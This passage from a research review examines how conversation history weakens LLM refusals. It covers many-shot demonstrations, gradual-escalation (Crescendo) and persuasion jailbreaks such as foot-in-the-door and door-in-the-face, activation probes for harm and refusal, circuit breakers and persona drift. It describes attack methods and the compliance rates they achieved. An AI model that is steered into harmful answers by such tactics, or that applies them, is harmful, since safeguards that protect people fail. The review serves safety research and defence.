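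Llama's compliance rate was 10.5 percentage points lower after 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations than with no demonstrations. If the model had been learning a general habit of complying, these 64 examples of compliance should have raised the rate.

It is less clear why harmless examples strengthen refusal. Dai and Patel suggest that they reinforce the model's usual character as a helpful and harmless assistant. But adding them also makes the context longer and the harmful examples a smaller part of it, which might weaken the harmful examples' effect without changing the model's character. OLMo showed no such dilution with equally long contexts, so length alone can't explain the result. The harmless examples came first in this test, so they didn't work by separating the harmful ones from the final request. The regression also assumes that harmless examples shift the log odds by the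 same amount however many harmful ones there are, which may not be true of a real model.

### What preference optimisation changed

OLMo's developers publish a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, so Dai and Patel could see when harmless demonstrations stopped having a detectable effect on harmful compliance. After supervised fine-tuning, the coefficient for harmless demonstrations, β₂, was +0.092, which means 31 of them would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. After direct preference optimisation, it was −0.011, not significantly different from zero. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but left the coefficient almost unchanged.

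At the first of these stages, OLMo behaved somewhat as though answering harmless questions were a reason to answer harmful ones. Fine-tuning might have this effect because nearly all its examples show an assistant being helpful. A preference pair that contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer gives a much more direct signal that harmful requests are different.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The preference stage differed from fine-tuning in both data and method, and either could have caused the result. OLMo is also the only model for which Dai and Patel had these checkpoints. Still, the result agrees with what Arora and colleagues saw in their small artificial models, where preference optimisation changed more than the starting tendency.

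### Recent examples count for more

The Bayesian formula in the previous section accounts for the number of demonstrations but not their order. Order mattered a good deal, though, when Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. Compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the final request. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came at the beginning or in the middle.

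Placing the harmful demonstrations last rather than first made a difference of about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Their arrangement made no meaningful difference in GPT-OSS. Placing them at the beginning or in the middle gave nearly the same result, so the effect seems to depend on whether there are harmful examples close to the final request, not on exactly where the others are.

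Putting harmful examples last mattered most when they were scarce. When only 16 of the 64 examples were harmful, Gemma complied with 51.1 per cent of requests if the harmful ones came last and with 22 to 32 per cent under the other arrangements. When 48 were harmful, alternating them with the others worked slightly better than putting them last, presumably because some were still near the end.

If the library assistant had revealed thirty-two endings this morning and discussed prose style since, those endings would still affect its answer, but much less than if it had just revealed them. A Bayesian account can accommodate this by giving older evidence less weight, but it then needs an extra assumption about how quickly the weight declines.

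### Copying the format without complying

Many-shot attacks still worked after Anil and colleagues changed the labels, which suggested that models learn more than a layout. To study how format relates to compliance, Dai and Patel began every answer in the demonstrations with the same words, either the neutral label "Answer:" or a cheerful promise to help. They then counted how often the model began its own reply the same way.

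Llama copied the format even when it refused: 86.9 per cent of its refusals began with the neutral label and 51.5 per cent with the promise to help. In the library example, the assistant would write "Sure, I can help with that!" and then decline to name the murderer. Even in the condition where harmless examples drove Llama's compliance below its starting level, it copied the neutral label at a very high rate. A model can therefore copy the format of its examples while refusing to do what they show.

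This also suggests that the opening words influence what follows but don't fully determine it. In Llama and OLMo, demonstrations that opened with the promise raised compliance by 9 to 16 points. But about half of Llama's refusals came after an opening that should have led to an answer.

Gemma, by contrast, began 52.1 per cent of its compliant replies with the promise, but only 0.1 per cent of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that refusal in Gemma overrides whatever format the model has picked up. A simpler possibility is that Gemma avoids beginning a refusal with a promise to help because that makes little sense. The neutral label should distinguish the two explanations, since it would fit a refusal, but Gemma hardly ever copied it at all.

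The promise also lowered Gemma's compliance, by 19 to 23 points compared with demonstrations that lacked it. Dai and Patel suggest that it made the model more cautious or disturbed the phrasing Gemma normally uses when it complies, but they didn't test either idea. The same words in the same place had opposite effects in two models, so "the model copies what it sees" is too simple as a general rule.

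### After a first harmful answer

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the conversation history. A real conversation also contains the model's own answers, and once a model has given one harmful answer, it may be more likely to give another. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, tested for this in 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet, all from 2023 and 2024. They attacked each model with one of four automated methods, left the exchange in the context, and then asked another question without an attack.

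Once a first attack had worked, models on average gave harmful answers to 53 to 65 per cent of follow-up questions about the same subject, depending on the method of attack. Claude 3 Sonnet did so for only 10 to 18 per cent. The average was 20 to 29 per cent for questions about a different harmful subject, which the researchers asked whether or not the first attack had worked.

The evidence that one harmful answer makes the next easier to elicit is weak. A follow-up on the same subject may require little more than elaborating on text already in the context. The first attack also stays in the context, and any wording in it designed to defeat refusals could directly affect the response to the new question. A harmful answer followed a failed first attack in about 9 to 11 per cent of cases on average, so a first success wasn't necessary. To isolate the effect of the first harmful answer, Yang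 and colleagues would have needed to keep the attack and replace that answer with a refusal.

Some conversations ran to five turns. In two Llama 2 models, the success rate on unrelated questions was between 3 and 4 per cent at the second turn and between 67 and 80 per cent at later turns. The later figures appear to cover only the few conversations in which the second turn had already succeeded, so they don't show refusal steadily weakening in a typical conversation.

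An experiment on persuasion provides better evidence about newer models. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles from social psychology on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which write out some reasoning before they answer. In 126,000 conversations, the researchers asked for help making six regulated substances and compared each persuasive prompt with a control prompt. Across all seven principles, the models complied with 35.3 per cent of control prompts and 51.3 per cent of persuasive ones.

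Commitment had the largest effect. People who have agreed to a small request tend to agree to a larger one later, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door effect. When the researchers placed a related but easier request and a full answer to it before the target request, compliance rose from 47 to 83 per cent. Compliance rose from 23 to 45 per cent for unity, where the request came from someone the model was to treat as family instead of a stranger.

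Meincke and colleagues warn against reading these results as a ranking of the principles, since much depends on how each one was worded. The baselines ranged from 19 to 57 per cent, which shows how much the control prompts differed. In the published example for commitment, the control is only the final request. The persuasive version contains one demonstration, which adds a turn, an answer and a good deal of related technical text, and any of these might have contributed to the result.

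The effect also varied across models. For commitment, compliance rose from 26.2 to 86.1 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 32.7 to 65.8 per cent in GPT-5 mini, but by 15.9 points in Claude Haiku 4.5. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that Haiku already complied with about 82 per cent of the direct requests. That left little room for an increase, so the smaller rise doesn't necessarily mean that Haiku is less sensitive to its history.

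### After a refusal

If earlier compliance encourages later compliance, earlier refusals might encourage later refusals. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, had one model hold five-turn conversations with six others in seven languages, pressing the same topic at each turn. At least one unsafe answer appeared in 54.7 per cent of the conversations. According to Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the figure in that study was only 6.6 per cent for conversations that began with a refusal.

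An early refusal evidently predicts later ones, but it needn't cause them. If a model refuses a request at the start, it would probably refuse it at any point. Singhania and colleagues also count a conversation as a success if any turn is unsafe, including the first, which explains part of the gap. In English, the models were on average 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns than after one. This implies that more than half of the successes came on the first turn, and a conversation that opens with a refusal can hardly be one of those.

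Jordan tested the causal question by making models refuse. In the door-in-the-face technique, the reverse of the foot in the door, someone makes a request large enough to be refused, then makes the smaller one they wanted all along. A reader might ask for the ending of every novel on the shelf and, after the assistant declines, ask for just one. In the original 1975 field experiment, half of the people who had refused a large request agreed to the smaller one, compared with 16.7 per cent of those who heard only the smaller one. Later reviews found a smaller average effect in people.

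The study tested nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of the 60 items was a request for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version of this request was to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.

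Every model received each smaller request ten times under each of four conditions: on its own, after a harmless factual question about the same class of institutions, after the larger version of the same request, and after the larger version of an unrelated request. When there was an earlier message, the model's reply to it stayed in the context. A reply counted as compliance only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was.

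| Model | On its own (%) | After a harmless question (%) | After an unrelated refusal (%) | After the larger request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 44.0 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 35.3 | 43.3 |
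| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

The figures for unrelated refusals come from a separate comparison, whose baselines differ from those in the table by about two points at most.

The technique raised compliance in four Claude models, most of all in Opus 5, where the rate more than doubled. It lowered compliance in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had no significant effect on the other two models. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when given only the smaller request, so the opposite results don't come from one being stricter to begin with.

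The label "after a refusal" somewhat overstates the Opus 5 result, because both judges agreed that the model had fully refused the larger request in only 57.5 per cent of trials. In the rest, it had often supplied part or all of the ranking, and it then complied with the smaller request at least 97 per cent of the time. After a full refusal, it complied 42.3 per cent of the time. Restricting the comparison to full refusals still leaves a gain of 27 to 34 points, depending on how Jordan weights the trials. But some of the headline gain comes from the model continuing an answer it had already begun to give.

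Asking a harmless question first lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points on average, and the drop was significant on seven. This is perhaps the most surprising result, and it counts against a simple theory of conversational momentum, in which every answered question makes the next answer more likely.

The drop disappeared when Jordan repeated the comparison on requests from public benchmarks, so it doesn't show that small talk makes models safer. It may depend on the kind of request in the main experiment. A plain factual answer about what advertising agencies do could make an unsupported accusation a less natural way to continue. If so, the models would still be continuing a pattern, but they would be matching the sober tone of the earlier answer rather than repeating the act of answering. Jordan did not test this explanation.

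### How far the refusal results extend

All 60 items belong to one family and are in English. Models helped write them, and Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts. The direct requests were then measured afresh, so this selection doesn't inflate the Opus 5 gain. None of the items is a request for dangerous information. When the models declined, it was almost always because they would be guessing, not because they judged the act itself wrong. The companies can change eight of the nine models without notice, so the figures apply to the models as they were in August 2026.

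In the benchmark test, Jordan used requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, giving 399 model-request pairs across six models. Making a larger request first did not significantly help with any model. The estimate for Opus 5 was a fall of 13.3 points, but with 30 requests, each tried once per condition, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7.

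Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a text to send, whereas the main items asked only for an opinion. To test whether this difference was the one that mattered, Jordan had 265 of the requests for usable material rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Each model had sometimes refused the original request, but it answered the rewritten version on all four attempts in 263 cases. About 29 such cases would have been expected if the rewriting had made no difference.

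The rewriting was far more effective than any of the earlier turns, but it was not a jailbreak, because the model explained a topic instead of producing what it had been refusing to produce. The set also excluded plainly harmful requests, and no control changed the wording while still asking for the same thing. The result does show that a borderline refusal can depend much more on what the final message asks for than on what came before it.

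Whether an earlier refusal raised or lowered later compliance also seemed to depend on the kind of request. In a separate set of benchmark requests, making the larger request first raised compliance with the smaller one by 20.5 points when the smaller one asked for an opinion or explanation, but lowered it by 11.7 points when it asked for usable content. Each combination ran only once, and Jordan treats the figures as evidence of the effect's direction rather than its size.

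### Consistency or persuasion

Meincke and colleagues describe the models as "parahuman". On their account, human writing is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments. Models learn these patterns in pre-training, and human feedback then rewards them for being agreeable. Alternatively, a model may simply tend to continue what it did earlier in the conversation, in which case the commitment effect would just be in-context learning.

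Three models appear in both the commitment experiment, which builds on an earlier answer, and the door-in-the-face experiment, which follows an earlier refusal. If models respond to social pressure as people do, both techniques should raise compliance. If they continue their earlier behaviour, only commitment should. Commitment raised compliance by 59.9 points in Gemini 3 Flash, 33.1 in GPT-5 mini and 15.9 in Claude Haiku 4.5. The door in the face changed it by −2.2, +5.2 and −16.0 points respectively, and only the fall in Haiku was significant. These results favour the second explanation, although a fair test would use the same requests and judges for both techniques.

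Consistency in the simple sense of continuing to answer doesn't fit the evidence either. Answering a harmless question lowered compliance in Jordan's main experiment, and harmless demonstrations diluted the effect of harmful ones in two of the models that Dai and Patel studied, so these models must carry forward something narrower.

Jordan proposes that a model continues the policy set by its last reply, so the effect of a refusal depends on what it covered. A model that has refused to present a ranking as objective fact can still give a hedged opinion, but it would contradict itself if it refused to write instructions and then wrote a shorter set. This would explain why the technique sometimes works for opinions but not for usable content. It also fits the finding that, in all nine models, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher after the model refused a larger version of the same request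 than after it refused something unrelated.

Consistency is least able to explain why two Opus models became more willing to comply after an unrelated refusal. Compliance rose by 16.8 points in Opus 5 and 10.7 in Opus 4.5, although the earlier exchange gave them no policy to continue. Perhaps a modest request looks more reasonable beside an extreme one, as some psychologists have suggested to explain the same effect in people. However, most of the other models became less willing, even though they also learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Differences in post-training therefore seem a more likely cause of the split than anything the models share with people, though behaviour alone can't confirm that.

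Recognition of the tactic is probably not the reason it backfired. The reasoning models in the commitment study did sometimes remark that the user was flattering them, but none of the 5,400 final replies in Jordan's door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion technique. (A reply need not reveal everything in the reasoning that preceded it.)

Persuasion is still needed to explain the results that involve no earlier turn. When a model complies more often with a request from a relative than with one from a stranger, the difference is an effect of framing, because the model hasn't yet said anything to be consistent with. For chained prompts, the evidence supports a narrow form of consistency, in which models carry over how they treated earlier requests of the same kind but differ in how they react to having just refused.

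This only partly explains gradual escalation. In models trained with preference optimisation, harmless answers on unrelated subjects did little or nothing to weaken refusals. If a series of acceptable questions leads such a model to a harmful answer, it is probably because the questions are related to the final request and move towards it, not because the model has got used to answering.

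## How the internal judgement of harm shifts during a conversation

When a user works towards a forbidden answer through acceptable questions, the last question may contain nothing forbidden. Suppose a reader discussing a detective novel with the library assistant has asked who was staying in the house, why the study was locked, and what everyone was doing at midnight. Then she asks, "So which of them had the key?" The answer, the nephew, gives away the murderer. But the question doesn't mention a murder or an ending, and on its own it doesn't even show that she is asking about a novel.

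If the library checked each message separately, it would find nothing to object to. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, points out that in real attacks, a detector that scores one prompt at a time cannot capture an intention split across several turns. The assistant evidently combines the question with the earlier turns, because otherwise it couldn't answer correctly. It is less clear whether its habit of declining, learned from blunt questions about endings, also responds to the combination.

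The same answer also has different activations in different conversations, because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. For example, "The nephew had the key" could follow the blunt question "Who is the murderer?" or the long chat about the house, its rooms and clocks, and the relatives. The assistant could represent the sentence as a revealed ending after the question, which plainly requests a secret, but as ordinary literary conversation after the chat.

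### The same answer with more of its history

Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for this shift in Crescendo, a form of gradual escalation. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that other researchers had hardened with circuit breakers. Circuit-breaker training changes the model's activations on harmful exchanges until they are perpendicular to the original ones, which disrupts the harmful answer. The hardened model occasionally produces nonsense where the original would refuse.

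Their probes, which were trained on single exchanges, classified an answer one token at a time. They were right for 99.7 per cent of the test tokens in the original model and 99.9 per cent in the hardened one. These figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers describe splitting their data by token, so tokens from the same answer could have ended up in both the training and test sets.

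They then took five conversations in which the attack had succeeded against the hardened model and kept the final answer unchanged. They first gave the model only the last question and that answer, then added the earlier turns one at a time, working backwards, until it had the whole conversation. Each time, they measured the share of the answer's tokens that the probe classified as harmful.

In both models, the share tended to fall as the researchers included more turns, usually most sharply when they added the first earlier turn. One of the five conversations was an exception, possibly because its subject was unlike the harmful examples used to train the probe. With the full history included, the answer's tokens lay closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones.

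In the library, "The nephew had the key" would look most like a revealed ending if the assistant saw only the last question. It would look much less like one as soon as the assistant also saw the exchange about midnight. Much of this shift came in one step, although the word "drift" suggests slow movement.

When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, the probe classified a considerably larger share of tokens as harmful, so it could recognise these answers as harmful in a different context. Removing the role markers made almost no difference, so the effect came from what the earlier turns said.

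The researchers also masked the model's earlier answers so that the final answer could no longer draw on them. In some conversations, more of the final answer then looked harmful, so the earlier answers had helped make it look harmless. In others, masking changed little, and the user's questions had probably made the final answer look harmless. Five conversations are too few to show which pattern is more common.

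Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each prompt lacks explicitly harmful content, so the model's activations stay in a harmless region and it complies. By the last turn, the context contains everything the model needs to give the harmful answer, but the model still represents that answer as harmless.

### The weakness that circuit breakers left

The hardened model was far less resistant to gradual escalation than its results on single messages suggested. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated attacks with 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals and at most ten turns per attempt. An automated judge scored 64.2 per cent of the attempts against the original model as successful, and 54.2 per cent against the hardened one. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8 per cent for single-turn attacks not included in the training.

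The last two figures come from separate studies with different goals and scoring, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the extra turns. Success against the hardened model also varied from 7.1 to 94.4 per cent depending on the goal. Because the automated judge sometimes classified successes differently from the researchers, they carried out the five closely studied attacks by hand. Even if half of the successes the judge recorded were mistakes, the rate would still be about seven times the reported average for single-turn attacks.

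Either shifting activations or mismatched generalisation would explain why circuit breakers are weaker in long conversations. They act on the activations that a model has when it processes a harmful exchange, so they would have nothing to interrupt if a gradual conversation never produced those activations. Alternatively, the hardening may not extend from single exchanges to long conversations, whether or not the model's judgement of harm changes.

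### Problems with reading the answer

The direct evidence for a shift in judgement comes from two versions of one small model, five conversations, and probes trained on single exchanges. The probes' training data is the most serious limitation. An answer at the end of a long conversation differs from an isolated answer in length, tone and subject as well as in how harmful it looks. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know how far their probes captured harmfulness rather than some other difference. A useful control would place the same harmful answer after an equally long conversation about something unrelated. If the share fell just as much, the conversation's length would be enough to explain the drop.

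All five conversations had also succeeded. The researchers could have added the same kind of answer to conversations in which the model actually refused, and measured the share there. If the share were just as low, it couldn't explain why the other conversations succeeded.

The probe also read the model's activations too late to explain why it complied. A model largely settles whether to refuse in the opening words of its reply, but the probe read tokens from a harmful answer already under way. If the activations at those tokens look harmless, that might explain why the model doesn't stop halfway through, but not why it started, because those activations did not exist yet.

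### Reading the question instead

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, took their readings at the last token of the user's message, before the answer began. They tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with three automated multi-turn attack methods, including Crescendo. They found directions for harmfulness using 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic, and tested these directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

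The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the direction does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

The separation improved as the conversations went on, particularly in the middle and later layers. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harmfulness. This may be compatible with the apparently opposite finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues, since one study examined the question and the other examined the answer.

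They also measured different things. Suppose a probe on the library assistant gives an average score of 8 to single questions about endings and 2 to other single questions, so the threshold for flagging a question is set at 5. After a long chat, final questions that lead to an ending score 4, while final questions in conversations that stay on prose style score 1. The probe would classify all of them as harmless, but the AUROC could still be perfect because the questions that lead to an ending score higher than the others. Harmful conversations could therefore look less harmful than direct requests while remaining easy to distinguish from harmless conversations.

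Separation was best when the model read the complete conversation and generally worse when it saw only the current message. This fits the library example, where "which of them had the key?" means little without the earlier messages. Compressing the conversation into a single user message also tended to reduce separation, although the same change made almost no difference in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests.

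Husieva and Alvarez point out that the improvement over time may have come from later messages stating the harmful purpose more openly, rather than from the models gradually working out where the conversation was going. The direction that performed best came from comparing the final turns of attack conversations with ordinary dialogues, so it may partly reflect the style of an automated attacker. Directions taken from different attack methods had only low to moderate similarity to one another, which may be a sign of this.

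### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Here, a model recognises harm if its activations distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in a way that can affect its behaviour. A model could give a forbidden answer because it failed to recognise the harm, or because recognising it no longer led to refusal.

Zhao and colleagues turned their separate signals for harmfulness and refusal into scores. The harm score was positive when, averaged over the layers, a message's activation was more similar to the centre of a group of harmful requests than to that of a group of harmless ones. The refusal score compared refused and accepted requests in the same way.

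In Llama 2, the two scores usually agreed, except when the model made a mistake. The mismatch occurred in both directions. For example, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had clearly negative harm scores.

The single-message jailbreaks that weakened refusal more than recognition of harm used fixed templates or strings of added tokens. Persuasion, which rewrites a request to argue for it, could turn the harm score negative, so in some cases it seems to have changed how the model represented the request itself.

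The researchers also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores barely changed. If harmful demonstrations in a prompt act like temporary fine-tuning, they might also leave the model's recognition of harm intact. The drift Chen and colleagues saw under many demonstrations can't confirm this.

An attack that acts only on the beginning of the model's answer is an even clearer case. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) points out that such an attack cannot alter the model's representation of the request, because the model computes it before the attack begins. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, the attack still reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent. So an unchanged representation of harm isn't always enough to produce a refusal, though it still matters to some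 extent. When the researchers weakened the attack so that the model refused only some requests, a probe for harm predicted which ones it would refuse with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72.

Different attacks can also bypass refusal in different ways within the same model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined three kinds of single-message attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal, and the model answered even though the refusal signal was present. Disguising the request as code lowered both signals. The rewording result is hard to reconcile with any account in which a single reading of the refusal signal determines whether the model refuses.

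Both signals became strong again while the models were writing their answers to the first two kinds of attack. Chua and colleagues suggest this came too late to change an answer the model had already begun. But in gradual conversations, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the harmful answer itself looked harmless. If both findings are right, gradual escalation may impair recognition of harm in a way that many single-message attacks do not. The studies used different models and trained their classifiers and directions differently, so nobody has yet compared the two kinds of attack directly in this respect.

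Four tests on the library assistant could help tell the two kinds of failure apart. In each, the assistant has just reached the question about the key.

| Test | If recognition has failed | If recognition no longer leads to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the signal for "asks about an ending" before the answer begins | Low | High |
| Ask a copy of the assistant whether the answer would reveal the ending | No | Yes |
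| Strengthen the signal for "asks about an ending" | Refusal returns | Little changes |
| Strengthen the refusal signal | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |

The second test resembles the yes-or-no question about harm that Zhao and colleagues used to separate the two directions. They also asked the question about harmful requests. Pushing the activations away from harmfulness made the models answer no, but pushing them away from refusal did not reverse the judgement.

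The test would be harder to apply to a long conversation, because asking the assistant about the ending draws attention to it, and the assistant might only then recognise what it had missed. The third test is therefore more informative, provided that strengthening the signal produces refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that pushing harmless requests towards harmfulness made Llama 3 refuse up to 94 per cent of them, but the technique was much less effective in Qwen2 and Llama 2. If strengthening the signal changes little in those models, recognition could already have been high, or it may never have had much influence on refusal.

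### Whether the shift causes the answer

Even a reliable measurement of the model's judgement of harm would not show whether the shift causes compliance or only accompanies it. In the proposed causal chain, earlier turns change the harm signal, which affects the refusal signal, which in turn affects whether the model answers. Some of these steps are supported by good evidence, others by very little.

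Earlier turns in a conversation affect whether a model complies with the final query. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the final query the same and changed the conversation before it. Compliance fell when they reordered or shortened the history. It also fell when they inserted a refusal, especially late in the conversation or in place of its opening exchange.

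Jordan found that a real refusal has the opposite effect in some newer models, so the result for inserted refusals may not hold everywhere. More importantly, the researchers changed the text, which alters many activations at once. The experiment therefore shows that the conversation history matters, but not which internal change caused the effect.

Li and colleagues also tracked the refusal signal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct by measuring how far the model's final-layer activation lay along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had identified.

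| Point in the conversation | Position along the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Direct request, with no conversation | 2.35 |
| After the first turn | 0.13 |
| After the second turn | 0.08 |
| After the third turn | −0.008 |

The signal fell at every turn, but about 94 per cent of the total fall came at the first. That first fall compares the direct request with a different opening message, so some of it may come from wording and framing. The fall that can be attributed to the later turns is consistent but very small.

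Li and colleagues note that a low refusal signal is also normal in harmless conversations, because they contain nothing to refuse. Zhao and colleagues warn that jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts may look alike just before the answer only because the model is about to answer both. The low signal could then measure little more than the model's decision to comply.

Li and colleagues' study tested models that were already old when it appeared in 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. The internal measurements come only from the smallest Llama model.

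The link between the refusal signal and the answer is better supported. Arditi and colleagues changed the signal directly, and the models' behaviour changed with it. If a conversation lowers the signal, this probably contributes to compliance. However, they tested isolated requests, so their results don't show that the drop during a conversation is large enough to change the answer.

Interventions on paired prompts come closer to testing this. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) replaced the internal state for an accepted wording with the state for a refused one, which restored refusal in 12 of 13 selected cases in one open-weight model. But an internal state also includes topic, tone and perhaps the model's persona, which may itself drift in a long conversation. Replacing the whole state can show that the cause lies somewhere in it, but not that the cause is the judgement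 of harm.

The HARC method provides some evidence about the link between recognising harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues trained models to activate their harm and refusal signals together, both when reading a harmful request and when writing a harmful answer. If models often recognise harm without refusing, this training should help most when a request produces a harm signal that can be connected to refusal. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2 to 13.3 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. For requests disguised as code, which produced little harm signal, the success rate fell only from 35.0 to 29.0 per cent in Llama and from 41.7 to 34.0 per cent in Qwen.

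The explanation predicts that pattern. But the method also trained the models to write refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, which did not connect the signals, reduced the average success rate in Llama to 15.7 per cent. For reworded requests, fine-tuning did slightly better than HARC in that model. Connecting the signals therefore appears to have some benefit, but most of the improvement in Llama could have come from the extra refusal training.

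A more direct experiment would measure how much of the refusal signal a model loses during a conversation in which the attack succeeds, then restore that amount just before the answer. If the model then refused, the loss was necessary for the attack. Removing the same amount after a direct request would test whether the loss was sufficient. The experiment would also need two controls, one that adds an equally large change in a random direction and one that restores the refusal signal in long harmless conversations. If the model refused just as often in the controls, the experiment would show only that a large change can cause refusals. Repeating the procedure with the harm signal would test the earlier step in the process.

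Until researchers run this kind of experiment, a weaker refusal signal is the better supported cause. A changed judgement of harm is still plausible, especially in gradual conversations, but the evidence for it comes mainly from activations from after the model had begun to comply.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives them another chance to connect a question with the earlier conversation. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested such models against gradual escalation. The original models gave harmful responses in 52.5 per cent of tests on average, compared with 15 per cent after training that changed how they reason about safety. In a published example, the trained model refused at the turn where the conversation began to move towards harm, while the original models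 kept answering.

A trained library assistant might likewise stop at the question about midnight, after working out that the reader was narrowing down the suspects. This shows that the context can contain enough information for a model to notice the direction of a conversation. It doesn't show whether the untreated models missed this direction or noticed it and answered anyway, because the training could have improved either recognition or the response to it.

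The idea of a single refusal signal may also fit reasoning models less well. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) suppressed a refusal direction in four such models. All four became more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the suppression worked less reliably than in older chat models and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent. Refusal seems to be more closely tied to other abilities in reasoning models, so a lower reading along one direction is weaker evidence that a conversation has specifically changed refusal.

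## How the assistant persona shifts in long conversations

Persona drift is a model's movement away from the assistant character that post-training made the default. A model can recognise a question as harmful and still answer it if it is playing a character who would answer. The library assistant normally replies like a discreet librarian, but after a long, confiding chat about the novel, it may reply like an old friend who has read the same book and might well reveal the ending.

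### One character among many

A model's training text comes from a vast number of speakers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A lawyer may write formally to a court and casually to a friend, but her values stay the same. A model that infers these values from one paragraph can better predict the next. Several researchers have therefore proposed that pre-training teaches models to simulate the people who wrote the text.

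In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) add that post-training brings out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. The user then talks to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. On this view, a refusal is what the Assistant would say next. Post-training has made the other characters less likely to appear, but it hasn't removed them.

This is close to the Bayesian account of demonstrations, except that the model now infers who is speaking. Examples of compliance would count as evidence, and so would an intimate tone or a question about the speaker's childhood.

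*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits were already present in OLMo-3 after 0.22 per cent of pre-training and remained largely effective for steering the finished chat model. Post-training, especially direct preference optimisation, suppressed the traits without erasing the directions.

### From 275 roles to one axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They began with 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five different role-playing instructions, which gave 1,200 answers. The questions, such as one about people who take credit for others' work, invited different answers from different characters.

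A judge model then sorted the answers by whether they played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in the answers that played it fully, and separately over those in the answers that played it partly. Discarding roles with too few usable answers left between 377 and 463 role vectors for each model.

These vectors varied most along a direction from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles were spread along it similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the models answered as themselves, they were almost at the consultants' end of this direction, but nearer the middle of the other main directions.

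Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation across all fully played roles. A high position on the axis means an answer resembles the default assistant's.

The axis is one useful summary of a persona, and others are possible. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast but treats it only as a measuring scale. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a straight line captures everything about the Assistant.

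Pushing a model's activations along the axis changed its behaviour. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen. After its activations were pushed away from the assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as a software developer with over a decade of experience.

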